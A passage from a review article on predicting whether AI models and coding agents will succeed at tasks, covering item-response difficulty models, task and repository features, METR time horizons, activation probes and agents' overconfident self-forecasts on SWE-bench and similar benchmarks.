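| IRT fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

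The last row is a generous upper bound because that model was fitted to the results it predicts. The 0.93 and 0.92 for new pairings are a fairer target. The full set of ratings covers about 60% of the distance from the baseline to that target on SWE-bench Verified, and about 35% on Terminal-Bench. The ratings therefore capture a substantial part of a task's difficulty but miss a lot of it.

### One agent on 45,769 tasks

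Because these scores pool many agents, their floor is well above 0.5. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) avoids this problem by studying a single agent, the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold. It uses a public collection of the agent's runs on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, with up to eight attempts per task and up to 100 steps per attempt. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and 17.7% on some but not all.

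Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 features of the gold patch, the repository and the grammar of the task description. They did not ask a language model for ratings because they wanted features that anyone could reproduce exactly. They trained statistical models on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, then tested them on the rest. The best models combined many decision trees.

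| Features | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | 13 | 0.846 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 |
| Task description | 27 | 0.599 |
| Repository and task description | 41 | 0.839 |
| Gold patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

The full model's probabilities were good, as was its ranking. Its Brier score was 0.129, compared with 0.219 for a constant forecast at the base rate of 67.5%. Success here meant passing at least one of several attempts, which is a more lenient target than an ordinary success forecast uses. But the AUROC was only slightly lower, at about 0.85, when the target was passing at least half of the attempts.

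Al-Haque and Johnson measured which features mattered using SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. The three most influential were the number of lines the gold patch deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the average distance between them. Higher values of each lowered the predicted chance of success. The fourth was the number of top-level directories in the repository. The easiest test task, with a forecast of 99.7%, needed a compact edit in two places. The hardest, at 1.3%, needed a patch of only moderate size, but in a repository with many top-level directories.

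Wording mattered little overall, but it mattered more for the 575 test tasks whose forecasts were close to the average of 68.5%. For 70% of these tasks, at least one measure of wording was among the five most influential features, compared with 27% for the easiest tenth of tasks and 7% for the hardest tenth. Common examples were the number of pronouns per sentence and the length of chains of conjunctions. Part of this pattern probably comes from how Al-Haque and Johnson selected the tasks. A forecast ends up near the average when the patch and repository features are unremarkable or cancel out, so weaker features rank higher. Even for these tasks, the strongest wording feature typically had only 40% of the influence of the strongest patch or repository feature.

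Task descriptions may still be informative despite the score of 0.599, because a count of pronouns cannot distinguish a spelling mistake in an error message from a fault that appears only under heavy load. Ge and colleagues' rating model uses the description's meaning, and on three of their four benchmarks the problem statement alone raised the AUROC by about 0.06 or 0.07 over the baseline.

### Features taken from the answer

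Solver researchers require that features be computable without solving the problem. The size of the gold patch breaks this rule, because someone must fix the bug before the lines in the fix can be counted. Benchmark designers already have a reference solution for every task, so they can use such features to estimate how hard a draft benchmark will be, but a user with a new bug report has no gold patch to measure. Al-Haque and Johnson say their method can estimate difficulty before a run, but their strongest group of features allows this only for tasks that someone has already solved.

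The best-known results of Ge and colleagues have the same weakness. In their standard set-up, the rating model has access to the reference solution and the tests even when it rates the problem statement. The comparison in the table is stricter because the model gets only the sources listed up to that row. Before an attempt, a user has only the problem statement and the repository. On Terminal-Bench, these two sources provide nearly all the benefit of the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, they provide about 60% of it, raising the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.797, compared with 0.845 for the full set.

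On GSO they don't help, since the score of 0.713 is slightly below the baseline. The problem statement in that comparison is little more than the name of the function to speed up. Much of the difficulty probably lies in finding the right optimisation, which the reference solution contains.

A forecaster could try to guess the properties of the fix in advance. GPT-5.4 does this when it explores a repository and rates how many files the fix will probably involve. This rating roughly corresponds to the patch measurements that matter most in Al-Haque and Johnson's data. But adding all the repository ratings improved the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.017, so looking through the code for a few minutes is evidently a poor substitute for seeing the fix.

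Al-Haque and Johnson's table seems to offer a way around the problem. Repository features are available before any attempt, and they alone scored 0.839, almost as high as the gold patch. However, this figure depends heavily on how the researchers divided the data.

### Familiar repositories

Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task rather than by repository. The collection averages 29 tasks per repository, of which about 24 would be in the training set, so the model had usually been trained on many other tasks from the repository it was tested on. Measurements such as the number of files and the total size in bytes vary little between tasks from one repository, and together they can identify it. The model could therefore learn that the agent usually fails in a particular repository without learning anything general about large or complicated code.

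Two of their results are consistent with this explanation. A forecast based only on repository features is nearly the same for every task in a repository, so its AUROC of 0.839 must come mostly from differences between repositories. A linear model using all the features reached an AUROC of only 0.750, compared with 0.863 for the tree-based models. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that the relationship between features and success is not linear. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because decision trees are much better than a weighted sum at singling out individual repositories.

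The tasks also come from two separate collections, and the features may reveal which one a task belongs to. If one collection is harder, a predictor could score better by recognising the collection, just as a model of auction running times could by recognising the generator.

A test on repositories that are absent from the training data would distinguish between these explanations. The new-task experiment by Ge and colleagues is not such a test, because it also hides tasks at random, and the standard prompt for SWE-bench tasks names the repository. A team that has used an agent on the same project for months does not need to know which explanation is right, because it can reasonably forecast from the agent's record there. But its forecasts may fail when it starts a new project.

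### Benchmarks that no agent has attempted

The best evidence on transfer comes from another experiment by Ge and colleagues, who trained on three benchmarks and forecast results on the fourth. Using ratings alone, they reached an AUROC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, against a baseline of 0.57, and 0.74 on GSO, against a baseline of 0.64. The upper bound was 0.91 for both. Ge and colleagues call the predicted difficulties a coarse first estimate.

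Some of the improvement over the baseline may come from better estimates of model ability rather than from task features. The baseline is each model's raw success rate on the other benchmarks, which overstates the ability of a model tested only on easy ones. IRT corrects for this by accounting for the difficulty of the tasks each model attempted. Better ability estimates would raise a pooled AUROC even if every new task got the same predicted difficulty.

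Embeddings also transferred less well than ratings. Adding them to the ratings usually helped a little within a benchmark, but when the benchmark was unseen, it reduced the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.67 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.74 to 0.72 on GSO. An embedding may partly reflect the style of one benchmark, while a rating such as "requires deep knowledge of the library" has a similar meaning across benchmarks. Because the ratings drew on the reference solutions, a user with only a problem statement can expect a lower AUROC.

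### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Perhaps the simplest feature of a task is how long it would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built a widely used measure of progress on this idea. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(s × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope s determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If all agents share one slope, this is the IRT formula with difficulty proportional to the logarithm of t.

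METR fitted the curve to about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that analysis, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.59 with natural logarithms, which gives a forecast of 81% for a one-hour task, 66% for a four-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. A task has to be about ten times shorter to raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, so this model's chance of success changes only gradually with task length.

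METR also tested the formula by grouping similar tasks into about 80 families and predicting each family's results from a fit to the other families, which the coding studies did not do. The version with one slope for all agents had the lowest error, which supports describing each agent by a single ability score, at least on these tasks.

According to Ge and colleagues, Liu and coauthors also reported in *BRIDGE* (2026) that IRT difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models instead of assuming a straight line. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for these models than a 3-minute one, and a forecast that assumes a straight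 line would overstate the difference.

The time a human takes on a task is harder to obtain than a count of files. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A timed human solution comes too late for someone deciding whether to give the task to an agent. An expert can estimate the time instead, but METR found that only 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For Claude Opus 4.6, a fourfold error turns a 50% forecast into 69% or 31%.

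The horizon also needs regular updating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the length of tasks that frontier models can complete. With the slope above, three doublings would raise a 50% chance of success to 77% within a year. Human times stay the same, so a forecaster only has to re-estimate h.

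Models have also become too capable for METR's earlier set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with that set. METR published a new version of the set in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. A curve fitted to coding tasks would give a misleading forecast for work that requires judgement, even if someone accurately estimated how many hours the work takes.

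### How much tasks of equal length differ

Even among coding and similar technical tasks, length leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The formula forecasts a success rate near 50% for all of these tasks.

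Suppose, as a rough approximation, that GPT-5 has a 100% chance of success on a third of these tasks, 0% on another third and 50% on the rest. Forecasting 50% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A forecaster that knew the true chance for each task would do much better, with a Brier score of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.94. The best achievable scores are somewhat worse than these, because METR runs each task only a few times, and some tasks that GPT-5 always passed or always failed would show mixed results with more attempts.

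Two thirds of the variation in this example is therefore between tasks of similar length, and a better set of features could in principle predict it. One candidate is how messy the task is. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks, and its earlier research found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Another candidate is subject matter, since METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The remaining third of the variation is between attempts at the same task, which no feature of the task can predict.

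## The case that models hold usable knowledge of their own chances

Outside forecasters often describe an agent by a single ability score, which can't show which of several equally difficult tasks suit that agent. Some researchers look for this information in the language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt and then uses to produce its output. They argue that the activations already indicate whether the model will succeed. "Knowledge" here means only that a simple calculation on the activations predicts success. The model may be unable to report the information or act on it.

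### Predicting "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and used the fraction that were correct as the training target. They added an extra output to the model for this prediction and fine-tuned the whole model to produce P(IK) at the last token of the question, before any answer.

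The table gives the largest model's AUROC on new questions. For the last column, training covered the first four kinds of question but not GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
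| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The probabilities were accurate on trivia but often much too low on other kinds of questions. The trivia-trained model gave nearly every LAMBADA passage a low P(IK). Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

The model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, P(IK), also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, although the training prompts had contained neither. The prediction therefore depends on more than the question's topic. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that the model might have learned how hard questions are in general rather than which ones it can answer.

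### How an activation probe works

Training a model to predict P(IK) changes the model. An activation probe leaves it as it is and fits a small classifier to its activations:

1. Put many questions to the model and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Run the model on each question again, stop before the first output token, and save the activations at the last token of the prompt. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the last token is the one that can reflect the whole prompt.
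3. Fit a linear classifier. It gives each number in the list a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum tends to be high for questions the model got right and low for the others.
4. Repeat this for several of the model's layers, each of which produces its own list of activations, and keep the layer that works best on a separate set of questions.
5. Test the probe on new questions.

The simplest linear classifier needs only two averages. Let μ₁ be the average list of activations for questions that the model answered correctly, and μ₀ the average for the rest. A new question with activations h gets the score:

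score = (h − m) · w / |w|, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

Suppose each list had two numbers instead of thousands, with μ₁ = (4, 3) and μ₀ = (0, 0). Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and m is (2, 1.5). A question with activations (5, 4) scores (3 × 4 + 2.5 × 3) / 5 = 3.9, on the side of the right answers. One with activations (1, 0) scores −1.7, on the side of the wrong answers. Researchers who want probabilities often use logistic regression instead, which applies the same sigmoid function as IRT to a weighted sum of the activations.

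Running a fitted probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to read the prompt anyway. But the probe may achieve a high AUROC just by detecting topics the model is bad at, so a test on topics absent from its training data is more convincing.

### Facts and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran such a test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a difference-of-means probe to each model using TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to five other question sets. One baseline was the confidence the model stated when asked. Another was a classifier that predicted the model's results from text embeddings of the questions. A separate OpenAI model produced these embeddings, so they contain nothing from inside the model being tested. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

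| Test questions | Probe | Text embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the embedding classifier was slightly better than the probe, so someone with enough past results did not need the model's activations to predict its success. The probe did better on new subjects, where the embedding classifier lost much of its accuracy. Stated confidence was usually the weakest of the three, but on simple sums the largest model's stated confidence reached 0.913, against 0.835 for its probe.

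The probes also needed only about 160 labelled questions to give robust results. Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had lower probe scores than those the models attempted and got wrong, which suggests that the probe picks up something related to a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy.

No method did well on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recalling facts differently from success at arithmetic reasoning. Arithmetic alone can't explain the failure, though, because the same probes did well on sums such as 5 plus 2. GSM8K problems take several steps. For example, one problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Perhaps a probe trained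 on one-step recall misses whatever determines success over several steps, which would be a bad sign for agents. But probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on new GSM8K problems, so the activations contain some relevant information.

### Difficulty for people and for the model

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on maths and programming problems. They used five small Qwen models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons. The maths problems came from GSM8K, a harder set called MATH and two American school competitions, the AMC and the AIME. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. The researchers estimated success rates by sampling 50 answers per problem from the smaller Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS. One baseline used only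 the problem's length, and another used its words, giving more weight to rarer ones.

Earlier researchers used item response theory (IRT) to estimate the difficulty of about 4,000 AMC problems from school students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues used these problems to train one probe to predict how hard a problem is for people and another to predict the model's own success rate on it. The table gives Spearman rank correlations between predicted and true values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

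| Predicted quantity and method | Qwen Math 1.5B | Qwen Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, non-linear probe | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
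| Model's success, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A model's activations predict how hard a problem is for humans better than they predict the model's own success, and the labels may be part of the reason. The human difficulty scores are precise because each draws on many students, while five attempts by GPT-OSS can produce only six different success rates. When a model solves nearly every problem, most problems tie at 100%, so there is no correct order among them for a probe to predict.

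The probes picked up information specific to the model. At all three reasoning settings, the probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted the model's failures on AMC problems better than the students' difficulty scores did. As the model reasoned more, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the students' scores fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one. A forecaster who relies on how hard a task is for people may therefore do worse as models improve.

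### Why more reasoning could make success harder to predict

The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. For GPT-OSS, they averaged the AUROCs over three sets of maths problems. The non-linear probe is a small neural network, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words |
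|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the information is still present at high effort, but in a form that a linear probe can't fully read. The evidence for this is thin. One of the three sets, the 2025 AIME, has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 93.3% of them at high effort, so the AUROC on that set depends on two failures. On the AMC test set, which had 2,975 problems, the non-linear probe did far worse than the linear one at high effort.

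The decline itself is better supported, because the linear probe's correlation on the AMC problems fell at each step, from 0.58 to 0.50 to 0.40. The decline may not extend to programming. On LiveCodeBench, where success meant at least one correct program in five, the probe scored 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 at the three settings. Its lead over predictions from the problem's wording alone was also small on these tasks. Those predictions scored 0.66 at low effort, and for the DeepSeek model they beat the probe by 0.83 to 0.81.

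Some decline is to be expected because a probe uses activations from before the reasoning starts. If the model answers at once, the result depends almost entirely on what it has already computed from the prompt. But a model that first writes thousands of tokens can try a method, find a mistake and start again, all after the probe has made its forecast.

AUROC can also fall without any loss of information. If a model solves half of its problems with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, a forecaster that knows these exact probabilities has an AUROC of 0.81. If longer reasoning raises the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85, and the forecaster knows the new values exactly, its AUROC falls to 0.64, because many of the remaining failures are bad luck on problems that the model usually solves.

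Lugoloobi and colleagues offer a third explanation for why the probes got worse. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, and this pattern grew stronger at higher settings. They argue that longer reasoning therefore amplifies the signal of human difficulty and separates it from the model's own chance of success. Their evidence is a correlation between reasoning length and difficulty, so it doesn't show that this made the probes worse.

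### Rankings transfer better than probabilities

The same problem can be easy or hard for a model depending on its presentation. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, translated 3,000 MATH problems from English into nine languages. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the test problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili.

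A probe fitted to Qwen3-4B's activations on English prompts had an average AUROC of 0.729 on the other nine languages, not far below the 0.758 of probes trained separately in each language. Its probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.031. Its Brier score was 0.213, while a constant forecast at each language's own success rate would score about 0.226, so poor calibration cancelled most of the benefit of a good ranking.

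Training one probe on a mixture of all ten languages, with the same total number of prompts, reduced the ECE to 0.043 and the Brier score to 0.190. This result and the low P(IK) scores on unfamiliar questions suggest that a probe needs some labelled results from each new setting before anyone can treat its outputs as probabilities. Paganelli and colleagues needed good probabilities because they used the probes to choose between models of different prices.

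### Probes on agents

All these experiments used single questions, which the model answers without taking any actions first. An agent's first prompt contains much less of what determines success than such a question does. A coding agent that has just received a bug report has not opened any files, so its activations can't reflect a complication it will later discover in the code.

Research on tool use comes slightly closer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes on activations from before the first output token predicted whether a model would fail a task without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that the accuracy of similar probes varied strongly from task to task. It also traces most wrong decisions about tools to the step between the model's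 internal state and its action. A model may therefore fail to act on correct information in its activations, and a separate program may have to read the probe and make the decision.

The most favourable evidence for tasks with many steps comes from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes items by following recipes, and in WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. The probes used activations at the end of the agent's first action, after the attempt had begun.

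On TextCraft, these probes had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for the two Qwen models. On WebShop, the smaller Qwen model's probe scored 0.59 after the first action and 0.90 after the third. A classifier that used only visible behaviour, such as output length, error messages and token probabilities, was barely better than chance after the first action.

However, these tasks are short. More than a third of the attempts ended within two rounds, so the first action was often a large part of the work. The behavioural classifier also did not see the wording of the task, which can indicate difficulty because recipes with more stages are harder. Ruan and colleagues therefore show that activations predict more than early behaviour does, but not that they predict more than a description of the task would.

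Coding agents work for much longer. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by two open models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with a median length of 52 steps. Their linear probes used activations from throughout each run to predict whether the current code would pass the task's tests, with AUROCs of up to 0.83. They then trained probes to predict whether the code would pass some number of steps later. The table shows approximate results from the best layer for one of the models, Laguna-XS.2.

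| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues stress the positive finding that activations carry some information about code the agent has yet to write. But the figures are discouraging for forecasting success, because the forecast has to be made at the start and half of all runs last more than 50 steps. The test may be harder than real forecasting, since it excluded runs of fewer than 50 steps and so left out the tasks the agent finished quickly.

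Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed runs by the same two models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They fitted probes to the activations after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The probes barely distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where 0.5 is chance. Forecasts made before the run can only distinguish between tasks, so this result doesn't count against them.

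A more serious problem comes from their baseline, which used only three numbers: the run's token count so far, the logarithm of that count and the number of turns. When they pooled all of Laguna-XS.2's runs, this baseline had a higher AUROC than the best activation probe at every point they tested, leading by 0.071 after the first turn. At that stage the three numbers reflect little more than the length of the prompt and of the agent's first message. A probe with 2,048 inputs may have been too complex to fit well on so few tasks, and the researchers left out Laguna-XS.2's runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory. Even so, the activations added nothing useful to a token count in this experiment.

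Activations also identify the repository almost perfectly, with AUROCs of up to 1.00. A probe could therefore learn only which repositories the agent usually fails on, just as a model based on repository features could.

None of these experiments on multi-step tasks tested a probe before the agent's first output token, and there still seems to be no published test of that kind on long tasks. Such a test requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can run it on open models but generally not on the closed models that many companies use as agents.

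## The case that agents' stated forecasts are too optimistic to trust

Anyone can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed, even without access to its activations. The most sceptical researchers argue that the agents' forecasts are far too high on average, and only slightly higher for tasks the agent will complete than for tasks it will fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, described the models of the time as "quite poor" at predicting their own success on coding tasks. The evidence that forecasts are too high is strong, but the evidence that they differ so little between successes and failures is thinner and varies by model.

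### Forecasts on short tasks

In the paper that followed, Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of self-contained Python problems. In one conversation a model estimated how likely it was to solve a problem in a single attempt, and in another it wrote the code. The prompt for the estimate included a warning that failing a problem the model had expected to solve would be "a very costly mistake".

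Every model the researchers tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance. To test whether more capable models forecast better, the researchers ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks of programming and general knowledge. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and the AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend. The Claude models also had more room to improve, since most had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

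### Forecasts during long tasks

For multi-step work, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told each agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success on the task. The first estimate came after one tool call, so it is not quite a forecast made before the run.

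All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became much less overconfident as it worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The final estimate ranked tasks significantly better than the first for only four models, all from OpenAI.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually completed, which at first separated successes from failures. On tasks they eventually failed, their confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, and the gap narrowed again.

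Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to do better, because reasoning training might lead a model to detect and correct its mistakes. The four they tested were no better than the other models, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues chose harder tasks and took their first forecast before any work began. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Each forecast came from a separate, read-only agent built on the same model as the agent attempting the task.

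| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Gemini's forecasts before attempting the tasks averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from task to task. GPT and Claude had AUROCs above 0.5, but with so few tasks the 95% intervals are wide: 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude.

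All three models ranked tasks by chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, when the forecaster could also read the finished patch, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the forecaster from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name that it could not look up. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

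A forecaster read the record of each run at three points during the work. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. GPT's and Gemini's estimates also fell. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet" and found it uninformative, since confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed runs. For Claude it was slightly misleading, because estimates fell by an average of 46 points on successes and 38 on failures. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second readings.

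Barkan and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction in Claude Sonnet models. The two studies used different models, tasks and forecasters. Barkan and colleagues had the working agent judge its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent inspect the record and told it to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend largely on who makes the estimate and how the question is asked.

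### Does a bug-finding prompt add information?

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for the estimate after the work. The ordinary prompt asks the agent to review the patch and estimate how likely it is to be correct, while the alternative tells it to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving a number. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The agent with the ordinary prompt gave it 85%, but the agent told to look for problems gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out.

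The new prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points for all three models and lowered the expected calibration error, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. However, most of the patches in this experiment failed, so anything that lowers every estimate would improve calibration, including an instruction to subtract 13 points.

To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell on average for successful and failed patches when the prompt changed. The drops should be about equal if the prompt only makes the agent more pessimistic, but larger for failed patches if it helps the agent find real faults.

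| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | p-value | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the estimates, and a standard statistical recalibration of its ordinary estimates made them much better calibrated. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as they should if the prompt adds information. But only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's succeeded, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

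The extra scrutiny more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. Because the review happens after the attempt, it also can't save the cost of making one. Kaddour and colleagues did not test a similar prompt before the attempt, such as an instruction to list the ways the agent might fail.

Another of their results shows that optimism and ranking ability can change independently. When they took the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, the AUROC rose to 0.68, the best result for that model, but overconfidence also rose to 44 points, the worst.

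### How firm the evidence is

The small samples do not explain the overconfidence. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a success rate is about 5 points, and the smallest gap between forecasts made before the work and actual results was 35 points. A careless prompt cannot explain it either, since Barkan and colleagues warned their models about costly mistakes and told them to aim for accurate estimates. Li and colleagues found a similar gap halfway through long web searches, with a mean confidence of 77% and a success rate of 31%.

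The claim that agents barely separate successes from failures is less secure. The intervals for GPT and Claude include chance, or come very close to it, but they also include 0.75, which would make the forecasts useful. Barkan and colleagues used many more tasks and found that most models did better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues also gave each model only one attempt per task, so luck limited the score that even a perfect forecaster could reach.

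Some of the optimism may reflect missing information. The forecasters could not see the hidden tests or any past results, and frontier models at the time solved only 23 to 44% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. A person new to the benchmark might also guess too high. Not knowing the average success rate can explain why the forecasts were too high overall, but not why they ranked tasks poorly by likelihood of success.

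A model's stated probabilities might also differ from whatever guides its behaviour. Barkan and colleagues found little sign of this in a separate experiment, where the models' decisions to accept or decline paid tasks closely followed their stated probabilities.

Models' confidence in an answer depends somewhat on whether they think it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that a user appears to have written. Kaddour and colleagues looked for this effect on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouring their own work can't be the main cause. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification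 Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. That may well inflate estimates made during a run, but Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts were just as inflated before the agents had acted.

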